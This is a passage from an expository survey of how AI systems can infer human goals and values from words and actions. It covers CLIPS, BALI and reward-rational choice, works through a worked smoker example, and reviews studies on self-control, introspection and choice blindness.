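CLIPS updates its probabilities only on what the person says and does, not on the robot's own moves. An outside observer can learn about the team's goal from both the person's moves and the robot's. But if the robot treated its own moves as evidence, then after standing still for a while it would infer that the person wanted a gem they could get without help.

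For each action it could take, CLIPS calculates how much effort it would then take to reach each possible goal, and averages the results, weighted by how probable each goal is. It takes the action with the lowest average. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door. One of them gives access to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one without having to know which gem the person wants.

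The model also allows for incomplete instructions, because it assumes that people mention only a few of the actions they have in mind. For example, if a person needs two red keys but asks for one, CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated household, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives. The assistant has to infer that they want three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems, each with four possible goals, and 25 household problems, each with six to twelve. They compared it with versions that used only words or only actions. A hundred people also judged the maze problems.

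| Probability given to the true goal | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People | 0.67 | – |

Certainty was impossible because some of the problems were deliberately ambiguous. CLIPS's probabilities for the maze goals correlated at 0.93 with people's average judgements. With the other methods, which included assistants that took instructions literally, reaching the goal took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as long. GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images, gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, little better than a guess. Much stronger models now exist, so this result doesn't show what a language model could do today.

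As in the earlier study, the researchers chose the goals, and a simulated person pursued them with help from CLIPS. The results therefore show that combining words with actions is very useful when the assumed link between them holds, but they don't show whether it does.

CLIPS models noise more flexibly than its predecessor. It assigns probabilities to 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates them as the person acts. To generate an instruction, the program runs the person's policy forward, with no separate setting to remove the noise. Some planning errors could therefore affect what the person says, but CLIPS uses only their actions to estimate how error-prone they are.

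The designers also had to decide how to interpret people who ask the robot to do more than its efficient share of the work. In the maze, they let CLIPS consider four sets of action costs, two of which made the person's ordinary moves cost twice as much as the robot's. Such a request can then show that the person minds effort more. In the household, they kept the costs equal and changed the model of speech so that people sometimes delegate everything that remains. They therefore treated the same sort of request as evidence about values in the maze and as a way of talking in the household. Both treatments are reasonable, and the designers couldn't have chosen between them from the requests alone.

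### Choosing words to describe what one values

The instructions in these studies are about what the robot should do now. People's words can also reveal what they like more generally. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. An observer who knew only which flight she wanted might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But she named the airline when she could have asked for the expensive flight, which suggests that the airline matters more to her.

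Their model treats each utterance as a mixture of two kinds of speech:

P(u | R) = α · P_action(u | R) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | R).

The first term is the probability of the words if the traveller only wants the listener to pick the best flight on offer. The second is their probability if she is describing her values without reference to those flights. Lin and colleagues set α to one half.

The researchers paired people online for a flight-booking game. One player received a reward function with weights for eight features of a flight, such as price and airline, and told the other player which flights they wanted. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games and tested the model on the 91 games with the highest scores. After reading a player's messages, the model had to pick the best of three flights it hadn't seen before.

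| What the model used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the words referred to | 52.8% |
| Only the description of values | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly would give about 60. Most of the benefit came from treating words as descriptions, and adding the other interpretation gained only 1.3 percentage points. The descriptions were most useful at the start of a game. Later, players tended to repeat the few features they cared about most, but each new flight they asked for still gave information about all eight.

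Lin and colleagues make two assumptions to infer people's values from their words. The first is that people ask for the flight that is best for them. The researchers set β to infinity for this step because players mostly asked for the best flight. The second is that people describe their reward functions the way the players in the training data did. This is a probabilistic version of the true-statement assumption, and the researchers could learn it from examples only because they had given the players their reward functions. The researchers suggest that future work study how people communicate their real preferences.

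The model also never observes a choice. The player doesn't click on a flight, so the model has to infer from the message which flight they want. It interprets this one piece of evidence in two ways, so the player's words can't conflict with their actions. Lin and colleagues point out that a booking site could let people click as well as write, which would give the model a choice to observe.

### Speaking to help the listener

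Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a helpful person would give an instruction and when they would describe their values. Their example is a guide advising a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The guide can tell the tourist to take the spotted red one, or can explain that spotted mushrooms are worth +1. If the tourist will visit H patches, of which the guide can see only the first, the value of an utterance is

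U = (1/H) · (reward expected in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) · (reward expected in a typical future patch).

When H is 1, only this patch matters, and an instruction is usually best. As H grows, a description becomes more useful because the tourist can apply it to mushrooms the guide has never seen.

The researchers asked people to play the guide, and analysed 2,772 utterances from 99 of them. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the rest. A program that took their words literally earned an average of 0.79 per future choice. One that inferred both H and the guide's values earned 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 earned by a program that knew the true H, apparently because participants didn't follow the theory exactly.

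This model links words to values by assuming that the speaker wants the listener to choose actions that score well under the speaker's own reward function. The words needn't be true. If spotted mushrooms are worth +1, a guide who cared only about results might claim +2, because the tourist would then pick them more reliably. A listener who knew this could still recover the guide's values by allowing for the exaggeration.

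But people didn't exaggerate as the theory predicted. They regularly chose the true description, even when a false one would have earned the tourist more. Sumers and colleagues note that this honesty would justify stronger inferences than their model makes. It is also some evidence for the honest-intent assumption, though honesty was easy here. The participants had no reason to mislead the tourist, and they chose their words from menus with fixed meanings. The researchers had also told them what each kind of mushroom was worth, so they didn't have to know their own values to be truthful.

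An earlier approach infers values from the sentiment of people's messages, without a theory of how they choose their words. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player moved a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, knew what the shapes were worth and could send any message after each round. The researchers' program measures how positive a message is, works out which features it is about, and finds the feature weights that best predict the sentiment. "Good job" counts in favour of everything the player has just collected. This relies on people speaking more warmly about things that are worth more to them, which is plausible for a teacher who wants the player to improve. But the program would overestimate how much a polite teacher liked what the player did.

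### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for all these kinds of evidence. Whatever a person does to influence a robot, whether they speak, push it away or switch it off, they are choosing one option from a set. To apply the formula, an observer has to specify the set and a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to something the robot might do. Switching the robot off maps to its stopping where it is, and leaving it alone maps to its carrying on. The probability of option c is then

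P(c | R) ∝ exp(β · R(ψ(c))).

If several behaviours are consistent with an option, the formula uses their average reward. For speech, the options are sentences, and ψ maps each sentence to all the behaviours that comply with it.

Suppose the woman in the café has an assistant to fetch her evening drink. With the numbers used earlier, tea is worth 0.2 to her in the evening and coffee −0.3. She could say "Bring me tea", "Bring me coffee" or "Bring me a hot drink". The last is worth −0.05 on average if the assistant is equally likely to bring either. With β at 5, she asks for tea 73 per cent of the time, a hot drink 21 per cent and coffee 6 per cent. If she had no preference, she would make each request a third of the time. Asking for a hot drink is therefore evidence that she doesn't much mind which she gets, even though she doesn't say so. We can infer this because the formula takes into account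 what else she could have said.

The assumption that links words to values is that saying a sentence is worth as much to the speaker as having someone carry it out. This is natural for requests. But when the woman tells her friend "I prefer tea", nobody is going to act on it, so an observer has to choose a grounding, meaning a behaviour that would count as carrying the sentence out, such as the friend ordering tea for her. That choice is a normative assumption, because an observer who mapped each sentence to the opposite behaviour would infer the opposite values and still predict her words equally well.

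Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type of feedback. This is close to the shared planner assumption, since the same rule produces both words and actions, though the amount of noise can differ between them.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, given the person's values, a mistake in one piece of feedback doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. If a systematic fault distorts both words and choices, the formula counts the same mistake twice. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

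The formalism can also extract information from the kind of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it or telling it what to do instead, which suggests that stopping it was more urgent. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, while comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. They didn't test a combination of speech and action.

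### Joint models since 2025

Recent systems relax some of these assumptions considerably, especially the short list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. For example, the person might say they want a quick Italian dinner and start boiling water. A language model proposes dishes that would fit and scores each one against the person's words and actions. As the person continues, it adds new dishes and drops those that no longer fit.

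BALI can also ask questions. It asks only when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its probabilities for the dishes, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then falls. If several pasta dishes remain possible, BALI might ask whether the person wants red or white sauce. In cooking tasks, it made significantly fewer mistakes than systems that used only words or only actions.

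Although the goals are open-ended, BALI takes stated preferences as given. It scores each possible action by adding how well it suits the likely dishes to how well it suits the person's stated preferences. The person's actions can change the list of likely dishes, but their answers are just added to the stated preferences. So if someone asks for a healthy breakfast and then reaches for the chocolate chips, BALI may update the list of dishes but still score fruit higher because the person said "healthy". This is the true-statement assumption, although a language model interprets the statements.

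*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns from people who physically correct a robot while talking to it. A push shows that something is wrong but may not show what, so a language model uses the person's words to estimate which features matter and how the robot should change their weights. The system treats these estimates as uncertain evidence about the person's preferences and combines them with the push. In tests with a robot arm and a driving simulator, this reduced the error in the inferred reward function by more than 70 per cent compared with using the corrections alone or combining the two by simpler rules. Because the system doesn't require every statement to be true, actions can outweigh words. But the words are useful only if they tend to point towards the person's preferences, an assumption the system depends on.

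*Masked IRL* (2025) takes demonstrations that people have labelled with commands, and uses the command and the demonstration to clarify each other. For example, the robot can use what the person did to interpret a vague command. The method requires both to come from the same preference, so a person who asks for one thing and demonstrates another would mislead the system.

Other designers have replaced the planner's formula with a language model. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build a structure that they see from different sides. For each design the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did. Nobody has to calculate the best plan or specify how noisy people are. The predictions might include systematic human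 mistakes, which the usual noise formula misses. But the model's predictions now serve as the planner, so the normative assumption is in the model's training, where it is much harder to find and change than a β in an equation.

Some systems do not use explicit probabilities. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes one called Tomcat, which prompts a language model with a few worked examples to reason out what a person meant by an incomplete instruction. Tomcat performed as well as human participants on a task designed for the purpose. According to the paper, all the systems in this line of work, from the Bayesian models to Tomcat, resolve ambiguity using only the person's earlier actions and the text of the instruction. Neither kind of evidence can establish that the person's words reflect what they value.

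## What should be inferred when words and deeds disagree?

A man tells his sister "I want to quit smoking", and an hour later he lights a cigarette. Most systems that infer values from both speech and action would misread him, because their designers assumed that people say what they want and then more or less pursue it. Without that assumption, there are at least four possible explanations. He may want to quit but lack the self-control. He may be telling his sister what she wants to hear. He may value both his health and his cigarettes, and have expressed only the first value, though he usually acts on the second. Or he may have wanted to quit when he spoke, but his values changed within the hour.

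All four fit what he has said and done so far, but they lead us to expect different things next.

| Explanation | Asked while he is smoking | Asked by a stranger | Offered a contract that costs him money if he smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control | Still wants to quit, and regrets the cigarette | Gives the same answer | Signs, if he expects to be tempted |
| Insincere speech | Answers to suit whoever is listening | May admit that he is content | Refuses, unless signing would impress someone |
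| Conflicting values | Wants both | Gives the same answer | Refuses, because he already smokes as much as he wants to on balance |
| Changed values | Doesn't want to quit now | Gives the same answer | Sees no need to sign, unless he expects to change his mind |

These are only tendencies, and more than one explanation may be true of the same man. (The perverse planners in the sign table would fit as well, but we'll assume here that he is roughly competent.)

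### How often contented smokers say they want to quit

In a simplified example, an observer weighing the evidence considers only two possibilities, that the smoker wants to quit and that he wants to go on smoking, and gives them equal prior probabilities. These probabilities and the other numbers are invented.

| | Wants to quit | Wants to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that he smokes | 0.7 | 0.95 |
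| Probability that he says he wants to quit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.315 | 0.2375 |
| Posterior probability | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The cigarette is evidence that he is content, but his remark is slightly stronger evidence that he isn't. Now suppose that everyone he knows disapproves of smoking, so that nine in ten contented smokers would also say they want to quit. The remark is then no evidence either way, and the cigarette alone lowers the probability that he wants to quit to 0.42. He is probably content if contented smokers make the claim more than about 66 per cent of the time. We can't find out how often they do by watching this man, because we would first need to know whether he is one of them.

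The audience matters for the same reason. If he makes the remark to an old friend who also smokes, he has little to gain by pretending. Perhaps he would say it with probability 0.8 if he wanted to quit and 0.2 if he didn't. The probability that he wants to quit is then 0.75.

Repeated smoking is weaker evidence that the man is content to smoke than the number of days suggests, because if he couldn't resist yesterday, he probably can't resist today either. If we treated each day as independent evidence, ten days of smoking would favour contentment by 21 to 1, and the probability that he wants to quit would fall from 0.57 after one day to 0.08 after ten. The later days should lower that probability by much less.

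### A commitment that costs something

Suppose a bank offers the man a contract under which he deposits money and loses it if he is still smoking in six months. Suppose also that he would sign with probability 0.10 if he wanted to quit and 0.01 if he didn't.

| Probability that he wants to quit | If half of contented smokers would say so | If nine in ten would |
|---|---|---|
| After his remark and the cigarette | 0.57 | 0.42 |
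| If he then signs | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| If he then declines | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Signing multiplies the odds by ten, which almost removes the disagreement between the two columns. Declining hardly changes anything, because nearly everyone declines.

A contract of this kind is informative because a man who quits gets his money back, while one who means to go on smoking can expect to lose it. But the ratio of ten to one, like the speech probabilities, is an assumption about his planner. It holds only if he understands the terms and acts competently when he signs, even though we are considering the possibility that he acts badly when he smokes. He must also have no other reason to sign. If he was trying to please his sister when he told her he wanted to quit, he might sign for the same reason, and an observer who multiplied the probabilities would count one motive twice.

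Even if all that holds, the signature shows only what he wanted on the day he signed. In the third week he may be willing to pay to get out of the contract. We could say that he still wants to quit and is having a lapse, or that his values have changed and his earlier self is preventing him from getting what he now wants. Both accounts predict the signature and the craving. To prefer the first, we have to make the normative assumption that what he wants when calm matters more than what he wants with a cigarette in reach. Later regret would support this assumption, but he would feel that regret only after the craving had passed.

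### Smokers who put money at stake

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a real contract of this kind in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Staff of a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao approached smokers in the street and surveyed 2,000 of them. They offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Clients had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and a collector visited most of them every week to take more deposits. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and the bank donated to charity the deposits of anyone who failed or didn't turn up. Another 603 smokers received cards with unpleasant pictures of what smoking does, and 616 formed a control group.

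Eighty-three people signed, or 11 per cent of those who had the offer. The published percentages imply that signing was only about twice as common among those who had said they wanted to stop smoking some day (about 12 per cent) as among those who hadn't (about 6 per cent). The ratio between people who really want to quit and people who don't could still be ten to one, because the answers are unreliable. With the invented numbers above, where half of contented smokers claim that they want to quit, a true ratio of ten to one would make signing only 2.7 times as common among those who made the claim. But if the true ratio were two to one, signing would raise the probability from 0.57 to 0.73 instead of 0.93.

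A poll can't supply the missing speech probabilities either. About 72 per cent of the 2,000 smokers said they wanted to stop some day. If smokers who want to quit say so 90 per cent of the time, this result could mean that 80 per cent want to quit and the rest never claim to, or equally that 10 per cent want to quit and 70 per cent of the rest claim to.

Signing also cost little. Nine in ten clients opened the account with the minimum deposit, which somebody might pay just to end the conversation. They deposited more later, and by the end the average client had put in about 550 pesos, which Giné and colleagues estimate at a fifth of a month's income. Clients who went on to pass the test had deposited 1,080 pesos on average, and those who failed had deposited 277. We can't tell from this whether larger deposits helped people quit or whether people deposited more when quitting was going well.

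One client told the researchers that he had joined to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. He did quit, and he said he had been ready to. But an observer who inferred that readiness from his signature would have been right partly by luck, because he also had the medicine as a reason to sign.

Of the 83 who signed, 54 failed the test at six months, but the comparison with the control group suggests it would be wrong to conclude from their smoking alone that most of them had never wanted to stop. Six months after the contracts ended, the researchers gave everyone they could find a test at a day or two's notice. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on how one counts the people who didn't take the test. The pictures had no detectable effect. Nobody had any money at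 stake by the time of this test, so someone who had stopped only to save a deposit could have started again. Lasting success is what we would expect if some of these smokers had wanted to quit and needed help, although six months without nicotine may also have changed what they wanted.

Refusing the contract was weak evidence, as in the invented example. Smokers who refused were about as likely as the control group to have quit a year later. Giné and colleagues suggest that smokers may differ little in how much they want to quit and more in how much they expect such a contract to help. Signers were more likely than refusers to say that they avoided places that made them want to smoke (66 per cent against 51). We would expect this from the table above, because a man with weak self-control has a reason to sign only if he knows it is weak.

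### Plans, predictions and later choices

Most people seem to know little about their own self-control. In the control group, 56 per cent of smokers said they would quit within six months, but six months later only about one in ten passed a test that required no more than a few days without cigarettes. Some of them may have been trying to impress the bank's representative, but a sincere person who underestimates temptation would make the same false prediction.

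To distinguish weak self-control from a person's awareness of it, an observer needs to know what the person plans to do, what they expect to do, and what they do. *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) collected all three. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either that day or on a later date. They also predicted how many they would choose when a later date arrived. The gap between plan and choice measures *present bias*, the extra weight people give to the present. The gap between plan and prediction shows how much of that bias they anticipate.

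Participants wanted 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from this that anything in the future counts for 83 per cent of what it would count for now. (Economists call this factor β, but it is unrelated to the noise parameter.) Participants' predictions of their own choices implied that they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their bias. So someone who planned 50 tasks for next Tuesday would choose 44 or 45 when Tuesday came, but would have predicted about 49. Estimates of awareness vary between experiments, and people may be more aware of their bias when it concerns smoking than when it concerns typing. Still, a smoker with so little awareness would say that he wants to quit, go on smoking, and see no point in a contract, so the table of explanations could not distinguish him from the man who is only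 pleasing his sister.

Augenblick and Rabin also found signs of *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that one's present state will last. A smoker who has just put out a cigarette feels no craving and may sincerely plan for a future without cravings. *Times Are Changing* (2022) examines how such misperceptions can lead an observer to misjudge a person's time preferences.

That leaves the possibility that the man's values changed after he spoke. If tastes drift at random, people should abandon plans to smoke about as often as plans to abstain. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* use this argument to defend temptation as an explanation. In an experiment they describe, 60 per cent of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30 per cent chose juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25. Random changes in taste can't easily explain such a large, one-sided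 shift.

But new information can also push choices mostly one way. Suppose that on 19 days out of 20 a cigarette is worth 1 to the man, and that on the other day his chest is bad and it is worth −30. A day ahead, he doesn't know which sort of day it will be, so a cigarette is worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 on average, and he says he doesn't want to smoke tomorrow. The next day he knows how his chest feels, and 19 times out of 20 he smokes. He breaks his plan almost every day, even though he doesn't lack self-control and his values haven't changed.

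Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that this problem is general. They consider experiments in which people choose in advance and then choose again after learning more. If each person has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, the results rule out consistent preferences only when the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare in real data.

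Strack and Taubinsky also show that one can identify inconsistency when it is possible to put a price on the options. If the smoker is consistent, the amount he would pay a day ahead to avoid tomorrow's cigarette should equal the average of what he would pay on the day, counting any amount he would pay to have one as negative. If his advance price is higher than that average year after year, bad chests can't explain the difference. An observer who sees only the choices people end up making, without stated plans or advance prices, has even less evidence. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that it is then very hard to work out what inconsistency implies for those choices.

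### Inferring values from a broken plan

A model could accurately predict the behavior of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still fail to identify what they value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) make this point in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They include temptation in their model of how a person plans, then infer the person's values and susceptibility to temptation together.

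They use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steep the discounting is. Value falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly after that, so two distant rewards keep roughly their true proportions, while a reward within reach counts for much more than a distant one of equal value. Each place a person might eat has one value on arrival and another a step later. The example below follows their set-up with invented numbers and k equal to 1. A woman starts three steps from a donut shop and five from a vegetarian café, and her route to the café passes the donut shop.

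| | Donuts | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Value on arrival | 10 | 2 |
| Value one step later | −6 | 12 |
| Total | 4 | 14 |
| Discounted value when she sets out | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Discounted value at the door of the donut shop | 7.0 | 3.7 |

She sets out for the café, which she considers the better choice, but ends up eating donuts, like the maze demonstrator that took a smaller reward on its way to a larger one. Evans and colleagues call her a Naive agent because she doesn't foresee that she will weigh the options differently when she reaches the donut shop. A Sophisticated agent with the same values foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop, as long as the detour is short enough. If the longer route takes seven steps, the café is still worth 1.6 to her when she sets out, compared with 1.3 for the donuts. Like the smoker with the contract, she gives something up now to keep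 a temptation out of reach.

The program infers from the naive woman's path that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she started towards it, but not so much more that she could walk past the donut shop. The program could not have inferred this if it had recorded only where she ate.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. After seeing the walker go to the café twice, 120 people thought temptation the most plausible explanation for both paths. Without that history, people more often explained the paths by ordinary preferences or by ignorance. She may like the second donut shop better than the nearer one, or not know that the nearer one is open. The program's results matched, because temptation produces these paths only when the two values are finely balanced, whereas the other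 explanations work for a wide range of values. The weak-control explanation for a single cigarette starts with the same disadvantage. Words could help in such cases, since a woman who says at the outset that she is going to the café has probably not set out for the second donut shop.

In the last experiment, the walker ate donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. A program that ignored temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. The full version gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 human judges agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. They also acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. The program considers only walkers who are consistent, naive or sophisticated, with some noise, so its conclusions depend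 on accepting that list.

### Speakers who may mislead

None of this helps if the man is lying to his sister. To handle lies, a model has to include how the speaker is trying to affect the listener. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with 225 simulated scenes in which two people share a house, and 900 multiple-choice questions about what they believe and intend. In each scene, one person may be helping the other, hindering them or acting independently.

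In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She tells him to try the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been trying to help, or she may have been trying to mislead him but wrongly believed the beer was somewhere else. Most of the scenes had this ambiguity, so Shi and colleagues put one of the missing facts in each question. For example, they might say that Mary has been trying to hinder John, then ask where she thought the beer was.

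Each hypothesis in their own system, LIMP, covers what the person believes about the house, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. Like the maze model of Ying and colleagues, LIMP uses Bayes' rule to combine the probabilities of the person's words and actions. In LIMP, a language model estimates the probability of each action and utterance, given the hypothesis and everything that either person has done or said so far. This means that an earlier action can expose a lie. If a woman puts a potato in the fridge and then tells a man who is looking for one that there is a potato in the fridge, she knows that it's true, so she is probably not trying to hinder him. If she told him to look in the cupboard instead, her earlier action would be evidence that she was trying to hinder him.

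| Correct answers | All questions | Is the person helping or hindering? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| LIMP | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 56.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 50.6% | 39.6% |

Guessing would score 33 per cent. LIMP used GPT-4o for its probabilities and still did much better than GPT-4o alone. Shi and colleagues explain that language models had far more trouble detecting a lie than working out what a liar would say, and LIMP needed only the second ability. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of these gaps. The human figure comes from 18 people who answered 90 of the questions. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the test covers only two people and three social goals, and calls for tests with real videos and more varied situations.

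The same approach works for the smoker if we split contented smokers into two kinds. Suppose half are pleasers, who say they want to quit nine times in ten, and half are frank, and say so one time in ten. On average they say so half the time, so the probability that he wants to quit is 0.57, as before. But if he is content, he is now nine times as likely to be a pleaser as to be frank, and this affects how we should interpret the contract. With his sister at the table, a pleaser might sign with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, and a signature would then raise the probability that he wants to quit only to 0.74. A signature in private would still raise it to 0.93.

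These numbers are harder to check than the ones in *MuMA-ToM*, where Mary lies about where things are and anyone can test what she said by opening the fridge. A lie about what someone wants can't be checked that directly, so the rate at which contented smokers tell such lies has to come from some other source.

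## How closely do statements about values match choices?

How often contented smokers claim they want to quit is part of a larger question about how far an observer can trust what people say they want. Because there is no separate record of people's values to check their statements against, researchers compare the statements with choices instead. They have found that people describe some of their choices much better than many psychologists expected, but also exaggerate what they would pay for things and sometimes defend choices they didn't make.

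### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of why they choose as they do, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices between options that differ in several ways, like the woman's choice among cafés.

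Each participant in the first study made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described the homes by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had preferred more or less of it. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as choosing based on a single attribute. The researchers fitted a weight for each attribute to each person's choices, then calculated the correlation between that person's fitted and reported weights.

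A second study gave each person a different random set of homes. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

| | Homes, same set for everyone | Homes, a new set for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
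| Counting only each person's three largest weights | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their use of shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. People identified the right combination of shortcuts more often than the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing, so they knew something about their method too, though much less than about their weights.

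Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three of them predicted 0.80. The scientists' predictions about the shortcuts were almost exactly right.

People could report their weights accurately without any special access to their own minds, by remembering their choices and inferring what they had cared about. To test this, the researchers recruited two more groups, totaling 421 people, and showed each person the 100 choices of one earlier participant. These observers estimated the weights the participant had used and were paid more for more accurate answers. Their estimates had an average correlation with the fitted weights of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' estimates did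 for homes, and five times as much for films, although the participants earned nothing extra for accuracy.

So people seem to know something about their choices that others can't easily infer by watching. Participants may have observed their own thinking, or drawn on memories and beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked. Observers who resembled the participant in age and background did no better than other observers, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

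But the fitted weights come only from the 100 choices that the observers saw. A statistical model that uses those choices therefore gets a perfect score by definition, and no report could beat it. The study shows that people often know what a good statistician could infer from their behaviour, but it cannot detect anything their words might add to that.

The conditions also made accurate reporting fairly easy. The tables listed every attribute, the researchers told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and participants had little reason to hide preferences such as one for large kitchens. Morris and colleagues expect that people may be less accurate or less candid about social choices, where the truth may embarrass them. The smoker talking to his sister is in that position. Accuracy also varied greatly between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing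 the researchers measured explained most of the variation. Even people's ratings of how well they understood themselves didn't predict their accuracy, so an observer can't identify reliable speakers by asking people how self-aware they are.

### What people say they would pay

A correlation can't show whether people exaggerate, because it stays the same if someone doubles every weight they report. Economists measure exaggeration by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) call the difference *hypothetical bias*. They found 77 studies that allow this comparison for consumer goods alone.

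The meta-analysis *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combines 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and estimates that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The overstatement tends to be smaller for things people buy for themselves than for public goods such as a nature reserve. Random error wouldn't explain the overstatement, since people would then understate the amount about as often as they overstate it.

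To correct for exaggeration in people's answers, an observer needs to know how much it varies from person to person as well as its average size. Suppose three people would really pay £2, £4 and £6 for a travel mug. If they say £4, £8 and £12, an observer can halve the answers and recover the right amounts. If all three say £8, the average answer is still double the true average, but the answers don't show who wants the mug most.

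Economists treat the payment as the correct figure when they call the gap a bias. That makes sense for a company setting a price. But as with the trips to Iowa wetlands, someone who wants to know what people value can't tell from the gap alone which source is wrong.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Some of the best-known evidence against trusting what people say about their preferences comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead.

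Participants objected at once to only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 per cent. They detected at most 26 per cent, even including the switches they mentioned only later. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Some reasons could apply only to the new face, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde, while others could apply only to the original, such as a smile when the new face looked solemn.

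Johansson and colleagues named this effect *choice blindness*. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. The researchers therefore raised the possibility, without claiming to have shown it, that people may also invent their reasons for ordinary choices.

Two newer studies suggest that many participants notice more switches than they report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the experiment with 77 students, who could press a button marked "I chose the other card". Overall, the students reported about one switch in five, close to the original result. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after the first switch, and a professional actor came in to fix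 it. He seemed competent in one group and incompetent in the other.

| Switches reported | Competent actor | No error, no actor | Incompetent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First switch, before the error | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Second switch, soon after it | 11% | 13% | 44% |
| Third switch | 15% | 29% | 30% |

Only the second switch produced a significant difference between the groups. Students who had watched the actor struggle may have started checking the photographs more carefully. Or they may have noticed the switches as often as the other students but been more willing to believe the laboratory had made a mistake. Either way, whether they stayed silent depended partly on how much they trusted the experimenter.

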